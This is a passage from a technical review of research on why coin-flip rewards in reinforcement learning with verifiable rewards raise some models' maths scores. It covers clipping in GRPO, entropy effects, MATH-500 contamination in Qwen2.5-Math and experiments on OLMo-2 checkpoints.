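where η is the learning rate, H is the matrix of second derivatives of f, which describes its curvature, and C is the covariance of the gradient. This is called the second-order term, because the first-order term, curvature aside, is proportional to the average gradient and vanishes. It can have either sign. It is small for a single step, since it depends on the square of the learning rate, but it can accumulate over hundreds of steps. Mao and colleagues offer the formula only as an intuition for accuracy under greedy decoding, which is not smooth: it jumps when the model's top token changes.

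In their runs from twelve checkpoints in the later part of OLMo-2's training, with eight runs at each, the average change in arithmetic accuracy under random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. Curvature may not be the main cause, because the optimiser and an extra loss term could also have pushed those runs in a consistent direction.

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues provide some evidence that the second-order effect can be small. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with random rewards, performance did not change under RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow an unbiased estimate of the gradient. They attribute the unexpected changes under PPO and GRPO to heuristics such as clipping. A first-order approximation implies that random rewards should leave a model's entropy, the spread of its probability over different responses, constant. Chen and colleagues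 found that entropy changed in their experiments, and they attribute this mostly to clipping and partly to the higher-order terms that the approximation omits.

### What stays in the arm

The random-reward arm keeps the full prompt, including any instruction about how to format the answer. Mao and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the training questions with random tokens. When they kept the mathematics instruction and the question and answer markers, 16 of 32 runs finished more than 10 points above or below the starting score. When the whole prompt was random tokens, none of the 32 runs did, although the weights had moved a similar distance by a rough measure. Average accuracy with the instruction was 17.5%, slightly below the starting 20.5%, so the cues made large changes in accuracy more common but did not reliably improve it. The random tokens followed somewhat different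 rules in the two conditions, so the instruction may not account for the entire difference.

The random-reward arm also still trains on the model's own responses. Random rewards can only reinforce or discourage what the model writes, so they act on different responses in a model that often shows its working than in one that guesses.

The optimiser that Mao and colleagues used, AdamW, averages recent gradients and rescales each weight's step according to how large its gradients have been. Each step therefore depends on earlier gradients, and a zero-mean gradient does not guarantee a zero-mean step. Wilson and colleagues note that the rescaling largely cancels the effect of shrinking the gradients by a constant factor. By the same reasoning, random-reward gradients can move the weights a long way even when they are smaller than true-reward gradients. AdamW can also keep moving the weights after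 a group with equal rewards, because its average still includes earlier gradients.

Many training setups add a reference penalty for drifting from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that corrections for reward noise leave the gradient of this penalty unchanged. When rewards are coin flips, the expected reward gradient is zero, so the penalty can become the main source of consistent change in the model, even with the same coefficient as in the true-reward arm.

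Mao and colleagues set the reference coefficient to 0 for true rewards and 0.01 for random rewards, so their two trained arms differ in this setting as well as in the reward. Their version of the term also differs from a standard penalty, because the reference model's probabilities drop out of the term's gradient. The remaining gradient tends to lower the probability of the tokens the model sampled. The term does not use the checker, so the invariance theorem still applies.

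### Equal steps can mean unequal training

Even with every setting matched, the arms may differ in how many groups produce a reward gradient. If a model answers a question correctly 90% of the time, all eight rollouts will be correct in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸), and those groups produce no reward gradient under true rewards. If fair coin flips set the rewards instead, all eight match only 0.8% of the time. Out of 1,000 groups on such questions, about 570 would produce a gradient under true rewards and about 992 under random ones.

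The size of the mismatch depends on the model's success rate and the number of rollouts. The table gives the share of groups with equal rewards.

| Reward | 4 rollouts | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin, any question | 12.5% | 0.8% | Below 0.1% |
| True reward, 50% success | 12.5% | 0.8% | Below 0.1% |
| True reward, 70% success | 24.8% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| True reward, 90% success | 65.6% | 43.0% | 18.5% |
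| True reward, 99% success | 96.1% | 92.3% | 85.1% |

A success rate of 10% gives the same figures as 90%, because groups in which every answer is wrong also have equal rewards. Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 rollouts from Qwen3-4B-Base for each of 256 questions, and only 164 of the 256 groups had unequal true rewards. If coin flips had determined the rewards, virtually all of the groups would have had unequal rewards.

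The mismatch also changes during training. As the true-reward model improves, there are more questions that it always answers correctly, and those questions stop producing gradients. The random-reward arm keeps updating on nearly every question, including those the model always or never solves. The arms therefore differ in both which questions they learn from and how many updates they receive.

A biased coin could reduce the difference if its chance of heads on each question equaled the model's success rate. The rewards would then all be equal as often as they are with the checker, and the average gradient would still be zero. However, measuring those success rates requires the checker.

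Dynamic sampling is a more common way to keep training batches full. The program discards groups with equal rewards, which *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls zero-variance prompts, and draws more questions until it has enough groups with unequal rewards. Both arms then get the same number of groups with a gradient at each step, but the true-reward arm must generate more text. With eight rollouts per question and a 90% success rate, filling a batch of 100 groups takes about 176 questions under true rewards and 101 under coin flips.

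Dynamic sampling also widens the difference between the questions the two arms train on. Under true rewards, it favours questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Under random rewards, it discards a few groups by chance and leaves the mix of questions almost unchanged. The invariance theorem still applies to the random-reward arm, because which groups are dropped depends only on the coin flips. Filtering both arms by actual correctness would make their questions more alike, but the random-reward arm's training data would then depend on the checker, and the theorem would no longer apply.

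One compromise is to use the frozen model's success rates to choose a fixed list of questions before training, and give that list to both arms. The checker then affects random-reward training only through the choice of questions. Because the list stays the same as the true-reward model improves, the number of useful updates in each arm may still diverge later in the run.

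## How the training algorithm turns random rewards into change

Without clipping, coin-flip rewards give an average gradient of zero. Clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move the model, can make this average nonzero. Three research groups disagree about its effect under random rewards. Shao and colleagues think it produced the 21-point gain of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Oertell and colleagues also attribute changes in accuracy to clipping and similar shortcuts, but they saw GRPO lower accuracy as well as raise it. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

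### Five rewards and ten models

Shao and colleagues used GRPO to train ten open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on DeepScaleR, a set of competition mathematics questions. In each step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 64 questions. The setup had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and the June 2025 version of the paper gives these gains:

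| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True | its answer matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority-vote | its answer matches the frozen model's most common answer out of 64 | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | its answer matches a most common answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains an answer box with something in it | 13.8 |

The majority-vote labels stayed fixed during training, whereas other versions of this reward take a new vote in each group. The incorrect-reward arm trained only on questions where the frozen model's most common answer was wrong, so it differed from the true-reward arm in its questions as well as its labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that this arm gained because many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, and because only responses with an answer the program could extract could earn a reward.

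The random reward took longer to improve performance than the other rewards. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed more than 100 steps to benefit from it and gained only 4.9 points on AMC, another competition set.

The probability of a reward had little effect on the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement. After a period of fluctuating accuracy, the model gained 15 to 20 points whether the probability was 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 or 0.001. At 0.001, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 responses contain any reward, or roughly one question per training step. At zero, training had no effect because all rewards within each group were equal.

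Random rewards did much less for the other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B clearly improved with every reward except the random one. The two OLMo-2 models stayed roughly flat under random and incorrect rewards and made significant gains only with true rewards. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the uninformative rewards. Wu and colleagues found the same contrast between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

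### Solving problems in Python

Shao and colleagues looked for a habit that set the Qwen2.5-Math models apart, and found one in how they write solutions. In 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code and then predicted the output, although it had no means of running the code. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without code. (The paper also gives 35.0% for responses without code, but only 28.0% is consistent with the overall score of 49.4%.)

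Training on random rewards gradually raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. The majority-vote, incorrect and format rewards raised it to around 90% within 15 steps. True rewards also raised the share quickly, but it later fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. This suggests that the model eventually learned something from true rewards that was different from what the other rewards brought out.

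Shao and colleagues tested whether code causes the higher accuracy by forcing the frozen model to begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python." Its accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 41.6% to 22.2% for Qwen2.5-7B. More code therefore helps only a model that uses it well. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92.2% of its responses, but it was right only 39.9% of the time with code, compared with 61.5% without.

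More frequent use of code probably explains only part of the gain from random rewards. If 95.6% of responses used code and accuracy stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, the overall score would be about 59.5%, a gain of 10 points rather than the observed 21. The switch to code could account for more of the gain if the questions on which the model switched were especially suited to code.

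Shao and colleagues also tried rewarding only responses that contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward worked as well as before on MATH-500, so other useful habits must have contributed. Avoiding repetition may be one of them, since a reward for responses that did not repeat any string more than ten times also improved the Qwen2.5-Math models.

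### How clipping can favour likely tokens

None of this explains how random rewards could make a behavior more common, since the updates they produce should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents the updates from cancelling.

Clipping matters because GRPO usually makes several updates with each batch of responses. In their setup, the model wrote 1,024 responses and the algorithm then made eight updates, each using 128 of them. After the first update, the weights no longer match those that produced the responses. For each token, the algorithm therefore computes

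ratio = the token's current probability ÷ its probability when the model wrote the response

With a clipping threshold of 0.2, the token's gradient becomes zero in two cases: if the advantage is positive and the ratio is already above 1.2, or if the advantage is negative and the ratio is already below 0.8. Under coin-flip rewards, the average effect depends on the ratio:

- Between 0.8 and 1.2, positive and negative advantages both count, and they cancel on average.
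- Above 1.2, only negative advantages count, so the average push is downward.
- Below 0.8, only positive advantages count, so the average push is upward.

Clipping therefore tends to return a token's probability to the allowed range, whose width is proportional to the token's original probability. A token that starts at 0.02 has a range of 0.016 to 0.024. A token that starts at 0.85 has a range of 0.68 to 1.02, but no probability can exceed 1, so it never reaches the upper limit. The same is true of every token that starts above about 0.833, so clipping can raise the probability of these tokens but never lower it.

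Rare tokens also reach their upper limit more easily. Suppose earlier updates add 0.2 to a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. A token at 0.02 rises to about 0.0243, a ratio of 1.22, and is now subject to the downward push. A token at 0.85 rises to 0.874, a ratio of only 1.03. (The limit of 0.024 is not a hard ceiling. The algorithm stops encouraging the token to rise further, but updates to other tokens can still carry it past the limit.)

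Over hundreds of updates, this asymmetry could make tokens that are already likely even more likely, an effect called sharpening. Sharpening would help Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which often writes useful code, and do little for a model without a useful behaviour to strengthen. In support, Shao and colleagues found that the average probability of the sampled tokens rose during random-reward training with clipping and stayed about level without it.

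The argument predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues called it a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work. The 2026 conference version of their paper presents clipping bias as the explanation.

### Removing the clip

Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. They deleted the clipping term from the training loss, put all 1,024 responses into a single update, or generated 128 responses at a time and made one update with each batch. With one update per batch, the ratio is always 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping never applies. In their main comparison, none of these runs reproduced the rise in code use or the accuracy gain over 650 steps.

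When the runs were repeated with different random seeds, accuracy varied widely with the clipping term deleted. Some of these runs reached high scores by chance, but there was no meaningful improvement on average. With one update per batch, accuracy stayed within a narrow range. Standard GRPO with clipping improved accuracy consistently across seeds.

The stable runs are weak evidence that clipping causes the gain, because they made only one eighth as many updates, which gave the model less opportunity to change. Deleting the clipping term is a closer comparison because it keeps the number of updates the same. But it also removes a limit on how far the model can move, which makes training less stable and the average over a few seeds less reliable.

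### Algorithms that stay flat, and a two-armed bandit

In the 2025 blog post *Heuristics Considered Harmful*, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues used random rewards to test training algorithms. An algorithm that follows the true gradient should leave accuracy flat when averaged over seeds. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with PPO, GRPO and two algorithms that do not clip:

- RLOO subtracts from each response's reward the mean reward of the other responses in its group.
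- REBEL compares pairs of responses to the same question. It adjusts the model so that the change in their relative log-probability matches the difference between their rewards. With coin flips, that difference averages zero.

Under random rewards, RLOO and REBEL left accuracy flat, while PPO and GRPO changed it considerably. GRPO raised accuracy with one random seed and lowered it with another. Under true rewards, RLOO and REBEL raised accuracy.

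The opposite results from two seeds do not establish a bias, since large random steps with no preferred direction could also produce them. A simpler experiment in the same post is better evidence. It used a two-armed bandit, a choice between two actions that each give a random reward. Oertell and colleagues gave both actions the same average reward, so there was nothing to learn. Training with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, produced no preference for either action, but training with GRPO shifted the policy toward whichever action had been more likely at the start.

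The bandit result matches the clipping argument. If the starting probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.2 would put the upper limits at 1.08 and 0.12, and only the second could apply because a probability cannot exceed 1. Oertell and colleagues also list normalization among the heuristics that can distort the gradient. For fair coin flips, dividing by the standard deviation is unlikely to cause the distortion, because the average gradient is zero even with this division.

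The experiment shows that GRPO can sharpen a distribution without useful rewards, and that this does not depend on any property of language. It cannot establish how strong the effect is in a language model, where clipping may apply to very few tokens.

### How large the clipping effect could be

To measure how often clipping applies, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DeepScaleR with random rewards, using the same learning rate, clipping threshold and group size as Shao and colleagues. Clipping was active for about 0.1% of tokens on average and never for more than 0.2%.

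Their accuracy results also differed from the earlier ones. Accuracy often improved without clipping and could decline with it. They then tried stricter clipping thresholds of 0.15 and 0.1, with six runs at each. Some runs failed to improve, but those that did ended near 70% accuracy regardless of the threshold.

To bound the effect of clipping, Chen and colleagues split the training objective into its value without clipping and the correction made by the upper clipping limit. They derived that, for 16 responses of 4,096 tokens each and a clipping rate of 0.1%, the average absolute size of the unclipped part is at least 17 times that of the correction. They conclude that clipping does not provide a meaningful learning signal.

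The bound alone cannot rule out a cumulative effect, because it compares sizes and ignores direction. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so over many updates it adds up more slowly than a consistent correction would. A consistent correction one seventeenth the size would catch up after about 290 updates (17²), and training includes 2,400 updates (300 steps of eight each). The actual correction may be smaller than the bound allows, or may not point consistently in one direction.

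The bound also depends on the clipping rate, which Chen and colleagues say is usually below 1% in GRPO training. At 1%, with the other values unchanged, their formula gives a ratio of about 5 instead of 17. The derivation also treats the several updates made with one batch as a single step. The runs that improved without clipping are therefore stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the bound is.

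### Clipping lowers entropy

In Chen and colleagues' runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy (the spread of the model's probability over responses) fell steadily with clipping and could rise without it.

They explain the rise with a second-order calculation. For a small unclipped step of size η, the expected change in entropy is approximately

−η² × Φ × (1 − 2^(1−G)) ÷ G

where G is the number of responses in a group. The factor after Φ is the same one that sets the variance of the random gradient. Φ depends on how unevenly the model spreads its probability. For a choice between two responses with probabilities β and 1 − β, it is

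Φ = 1 + (1 − 2β) × ln(β ÷ (1 − β))

At β = 0.5, Φ is 1, so entropy falls on average. The split is even at that point, and any step away from it lowers entropy. At β = 0.9, Φ is about −0.76, so entropy rises on average. Φ changes sign at β values of about 0.176 and 0.824.

Chen and colleagues estimated Φ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 64 responses to each of 500 training questions. Φ was negative for 358 of the questions, which is consistent with the rise in entropy they saw without clipping. Their formula for clipped training has an extra term that can outweigh this rise, and the formula predicts falling entropy at the settings they used.

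However, lower entropy did not reliably improve accuracy. In unclipped runs on DeepScaleR, accuracy improved even as entropy rose. When Chen and colleagues trained the same model with clipping on harder questions from past AIME competitions, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. Concentrating probability on favoured responses helps if those responses are correct, but on hard questions they are often wrong.

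On this account, clipping mainly keeps training stable. An extreme example is R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Without clipping, random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but at around step 150 the gradients exploded and accuracy dropped sharply. *Checking the Checkers* describes another study, in which restoring clipping under noisy rewards raised accuracy by about 6 points.

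### The reward-misalignment model

Chen and colleagues also propose a simple model of which language models are likely to benefit from random rewards. It measures how much credit correct responses lose when coin flips replace the checker.

Suppose 12 of 16 responses are correct. Under true rewards, the group mean is 0.75, so each correct response ends up 0.25 above the mean, for a total of 3. Under coin flips, the correct responses' total averages zero, so they lose 3 on average. Chen and colleagues call this loss the damage. For n correct responses in a group of G,

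average damage = n × (G − n) ÷ G

variance of the damage = n × (G − n) ÷ (4G)

With 16 responses, the average damage is 4 when 8 are correct, 3 when 12 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. The variance falls in the same proportion. Chen and colleagues use this to explain why accuracy fluctuates less during training in models starting near 70% than in those starting near 50%.

They also separate two errors a coin flip can make, rewarding a wrong response and failing to reward a correct one. As the number of correct responses rises above half, a smaller share of the damage comes from groups with more rewarded wrong responses than unrewarded correct ones. They infer that stronger models are more likely to improve, because random rewards reinforce fewer of their mistakes.

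This plausibly explains stability but does not explain gains well. The damage formula is symmetrical, so damage is as small for a model with 1 correct response out of 16 as for one with 15. Damage falls with strength only when more than half of the responses are correct. More importantly, the average damage always equals the full credit that true rewards would have given. It is small for a strong model because true rewards would have added little. A model can therefore lose less relative to true-reward training without improving on the frozen model.

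Chen and colleagues' tests on other models fit the general prediction that stronger models improve more. With clipping and a limit of 8,192 tokens per response, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not. When trained on the AIME questions, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B made steady early gains, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress.

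These comparisons do not isolate the effect of model strength, because R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ had already learned to write long chains of reasoning and had a higher token limit than Qwen2.5-Math-7B. If R1-Distill-Llama-8B often ran out of tokens before answering, part of its gain could have come from learning to finish sooner. QwQ also comes from Qwen's developer, so it is a weaker test of whether the effect extends beyond the Qwen family. Mao and colleagues report that two versions of a model changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and random rewards. A formula based only on the number of correct responses cannot explain this difference.

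### Where the three accounts agree and conflict

All three groups accept that the average gradient is zero without clipping. Their results also indicate that clipping favours outputs the model was already likely to produce. Token probabilities rose in Shao and colleagues' runs, GRPO favoured the more likely action in the bandit, and entropy fell in Chen and colleagues' runs. The groups disagree about whether this effect raises accuracy.

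| | Shao and colleagues | Oertell and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | DeepScaleR | MATH | DeepScaleR |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 128 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B with clipping | Consistent gains | Gain or loss, depending on the seed | Gains in some runs, none or a decline in others |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B without clipping | No average gain, some strong runs | Flat (RLOO and REBEL) | Frequent gains |

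The learning rate could explain why RLOO and REBEL stayed flat while Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs moved. The second-order effect of random steps depends on the square of the learning rate, so at one fifth of the rate, the effect per step is about one twenty-fifth as large. Chen and colleagues add that the published results are not directly comparable, and that Oertell and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens. The contrast between RLOO and GRPO is still evidence about the algorithms if both ran with the same settings.

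Shao et al. and Chen et al. used the same learning rate, so it cannot explain why their results disagree. Chance may explain part of the disagreement. If each run had a 50% chance of improving, at least five out of six runs would have the same outcome 22% of the time. With only a few seeds, unclipped training could therefore look useless in one paper and helpful in another. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the clipped runs, which improved consistently in one paper and unreliably in the other.

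Chen and colleagues say the prompt was the one setting they did not match. They say their prompt told the model to put its final answer in a box and Shao and colleagues' prompt did not. But Shao and colleagues say they used the default Qwen2.5-Math system prompt, which contains that instruction. The two prompts may have differed in some other way, and this model is sensitive enough to prompts for that to matter. In Shao and colleagues' tests, the frozen model scored from 49.4% to 68.8% across five prompts.

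The Llama results conflict less than they seem to, because the models started at different levels of accuracy. Shao and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned Llama models, and the 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned one started at 36.8% on MATH-500. Chen and colleagues saw gains in a distilled model that started at 65.6%. Random rewards could fail on the weaker models and help the stronger one whether or not clipping causes the gains.

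For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the successful runs in both papers ended at about 70%. Karan and Du got nearly the same score, 69.0%, from the frozen model by lowering its temperature. The match suggests that random-reward training mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do. Clipping could do this by sharpening the model, but Chen and colleagues' unclipped runs improved while entropy rose, so random-reward training must be able to improve the model in at least one other way.

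## How the model, the prompts and the benchmark shape the random-reward result

Shao and colleagues used the same algorithm and training questions for every model they tested, yet random rewards added 21 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 and did little for Llama, so the difference must come at least partly from the models. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues compared two explanations. The first was that Qwen2.5 had already seen answers to the benchmark questions (contamination), and almost any further training might help it recall them. The second was that Qwen2.5 is better at mathematics, so even noisy updates bring out a real ability. If the second explanation is right, random rewards should also raise scores on questions the model cannot have seen.

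### Signs that Qwen2.5 had seen MATH-500

To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave each model the first 60% of a question, without a chat template, and let it continue with greedy decoding. The table shows how often the continuation matched the rest of the question exactly.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
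| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MinervaMath | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some endings are easy to guess, but that cannot explain why Llama completed so few of the same MATH-500 questions. It also probably doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 questions but none from AIME 2025, a contest of the same kind held after the model's release.

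Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also answer many MATH-500 questions from only part of their text. Given the first 60% of each question, it answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. Given the first 40%, Qwen still answered 41.2% correctly. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% and Llama 1%. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B saw only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It wrote the benchmark's actual condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then a worked solution with the correct answer, 7. Llama made up a different question.

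This is strong evidence of contamination, but contamination alone does not produce a gain from random rewards. Qwen2.5-7B completed a fifth of the MATH-500 questions, yet every reward in Shao and colleagues' experiments clearly improved it except the random one. When Wu and colleagues repeated the training on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version tuned to follow instructions, the gains were marginal.

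### Random rewards on new arithmetic

Wu and colleagues created a benchmark called RandomCalculation by writing a program that generates arithmetic problems no model could have memorised. The problems use 1 to 20 operations to combine whole numbers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, with 700 problems for training and 300 for validation in each case.

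The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward of 1 or 0 would almost never be 1. The true-reward arm therefore used a graded reward:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| ÷ |b|, 1)

Here a is the model's answer and b is the correct answer. The full formula adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid division by zero. If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 scores 1 − 0.1 − 0.001 = 0.899, and an answer of 150 scores 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

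With this reward, the model improved steadily and ended above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards, and rewards for matching a wrong majority answer, left it near its starting level or gave small, unstable gains. Wu and colleagues attribute these gains to the model learning the answer format. The gains faded as the problems lengthened from 5 steps to 10. A reward for wrong answers made performance collapse. From these results, they reject mathematical strength as the explanation and conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

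They also connect contamination to clipping, which can raise the probability of very likely tokens but never lower it. They report that tokens typically have high probabilities in correct MATH-500 answers and probabilities of about 0.5 in 10-step calculations. A token at 0.5 can cross either of its limits, 0.4 or 0.6, so the upward and downward pushes roughly balance. Clipping would then strengthen memorised answers and do little for new calculations. But this argument depends on clipping having a large enough effect, which Chen and colleagues dispute. A high probability is also weak evidence of memory, since a model can also be confident because a step is easy.

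The two benchmark comparisons differed not only in contamination but also in their training and test questions, which changed from competition problems to bare calculations. Habits that help with MATH-500, such as writing a solution as Python code, may do little for a 10-step calculation with long decimals. A model with a real but narrow ability might therefore gain on MATH-500 and not on RandomCalculation, even if it had memorised nothing. The graded reward also gave the true-reward arm more information than a right-or-wrong reward would have, so the size of its lead does not carry over to ordinary RLVR.

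Wu and colleagues also cite how much the responses changed during training as evidence for memory. They measured the overlap in wording between responses before and after training on a scale from 0 to 1. Under random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both RandomCalculation sets. Under true rewards, it was 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on RandomCalculation. Most of the difference between the benchmarks therefore appears with either reward, and may only reflect how much the wording of long calculations varies.

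### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to find which parts of Qwen2.5-Math-7B recall memorised answers. They compared the original model with a copy trained on spurious rewards, a term they use for random, incorrect and format-only rewards.

Yan and colleagues first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. As Qwen trained, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell while that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. They interpret Qwen's result as a sign that it was learning a shortcut from question to stored answer at the expense of general language modelling. The models were trained with rewards for incorrect answers, so these measurements are only indirect evidence about random rewards.

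Yan and colleagues next selected the questions that the model got wrong before spurious training and right afterwards, and treated them as leaked. In layers 18 to 20 of the trained model, they then restored the original weights of the feed-forward blocks, which researchers often regard as a layer's store of facts. Accuracy on the selected MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The original model scored 78% on the same questions, so the restoration removed 12 of the 20 points gained. Doing the same to layers 21 and 22 removed 6.

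That 78% is surprising because the original model had supposedly failed these questions. The test that selected the questions and the test that produced the 78% must have differed in sampling, prompt or some other setting, which suggests that the original model could already answer many of the questions under some settings.

In a second intervention, Yan and colleagues scaled the activity of ten neurons in a layer up or down while the model was answering. Layer 18 was the most sensitive. On contaminated data, suppressing its ten chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 3.8 points, and amplifying them raised it by 4.4. Some effect in this direction was expected, because the researchers chose neurons using a formula that gave higher scores to those linked to the words of the correct answer. But the same procedure gave no consistent pattern on LiveMathBench, which suggests that the choice of neurons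 does not fully explain the effect.

The third intervention was more selective, suppressing neurons in layer 19 only when a small classifier gave a question a very high score for signs of leakage. It did so for 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly solved, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong, lowering accuracy from 100% to 85.2%. The classifier never triggered suppression on AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench. The 19 changed answers are direct evidence that the model's correct answers to those questions depended on the suspected shortcut. The model may have reached the other 109 answers through a shortcut that the intervention missed, or without one.

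All three interventions share a difficulty. Questions that a model has only just become able to answer are likely to be borderline, so almost any disturbance may make it fail some of them. Yan and colleagues address this with LiveMathBench, where accuracy stayed at 70% whichever layers they reset. But LiveMathBench has only 100 questions, and the trained model solved 21 of them in the test of the selective intervention, so the 70% is probably based on few questions.

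Yan and colleagues chose MinervaMath as a contaminated benchmark because spurious training sharply changed the model's score on it. Resetting layers 18 to 20 lowered the score by 16 points, a larger drop than on MATH-500. Yet Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each question, could complete only 1 of the 272. Either the model had memorised the answers without the wording of the questions, or these layers also matter for something other than memorised answers.

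Scores on LiveMathBench also rose slightly, and contamination cannot easily explain the gain. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so the cause was probably something all three kinds of training share. Yan and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model learned a more standard way of laying out solutions and made better use of abilities it already had. The gain is too small to account for the result on MATH-500, but it shows that part of the effect can occur on an uncontaminated benchmark.

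### Identical training, different gains

Mao and colleagues provide stronger evidence that random rewards can help without memorised answers. They generated 1,000 arithmetic word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. They took two checkpoints (saved versions) of OLMo-2. The earlier one came from the end of pre-training, after 3,896 billion tokens. The later one was trained on 5 billion more tokens in a stage called mid-training, which used a higher proportion of high-quality and task-focused text.

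Two models normally write different responses, so a difference in their gains could come from the responses or from the models. To separate these causes, Mao and colleagues had each frozen checkpoint write a set of responses, drew random rewards for them, and trained both checkpoints on each set with the same rewards. They ran each combination of checkpoint and response set 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

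| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later checkpoint | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models whose responses are mostly correct. That alone cannot explain the difference, because both checkpoints trained on the same correct responses and the same rewarded mistakes.

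The experiment gives both checkpoints the same responses and advantages, but the gradient also depends on each response's score, the direction of weight change that would make the response more likely. This score depends on the model's current weights, so the same random rewards move the two checkpoints in different directions.

Chen and colleagues' account may still explain why, in the table, both checkpoints gained more from the responses of the later checkpoint, which is the more accurate of the two.

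A single run produced most of the 4.5-point average gain. That run rose by 66.5 points, from 13.5% to 80.0%, which alone adds 4.2 points to an average over 16 runs. The other 15 gained about 0.4 points on average, no better than the earlier checkpoint did on the same responses. The comparison on the later checkpoint's responses is more robust, because the average gains are still about 11.7 and 2.3 points without the best run on each side.

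Training on stored responses also removes a feedback loop from ordinary reinforcement learning. If random updates make a model show its working more often, its next responses will contain more working, and later random rewards will apply to those responses. Stored responses stay the same as the model changes. The experiment therefore shows that the starting weights affect what a model gains from given data, but it does not measure how much they matter in normal training. Mao and colleagues say the experiment does not contradict Chen and colleagues' analysis, which concerns models training on their own responses.

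The test problems were newly generated, so recall of specific answers is unlikely to explain the gains. Familiarity with the type of problem is a more likely explanation, because OLMo-2's mid-training data included the training questions of the school mathematics set GSM8K and similar material. Mao and colleagues argue that a model that applies a familiar procedure to a new problem is generalising, not remembering an answer. On that view, random-reward training brings out an ability that comes partly from earlier practice with similar problems. But this also means that the experiment cannot separate the effect of a general improvement in the later checkpoint from that of recent exposure to this kind of question.

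These results seem to conflict with the lack of reliable gains on RandomCalculation, which was also new arithmetic. However, RandomCalculation's long calculations with decimals are very different from the short word problems used here. Both groups also found random-reward training unstable. When one run in 16 can gain 66 points while most of the others barely move, a handful of runs could easily show no gain.

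### How much the instruction contributes

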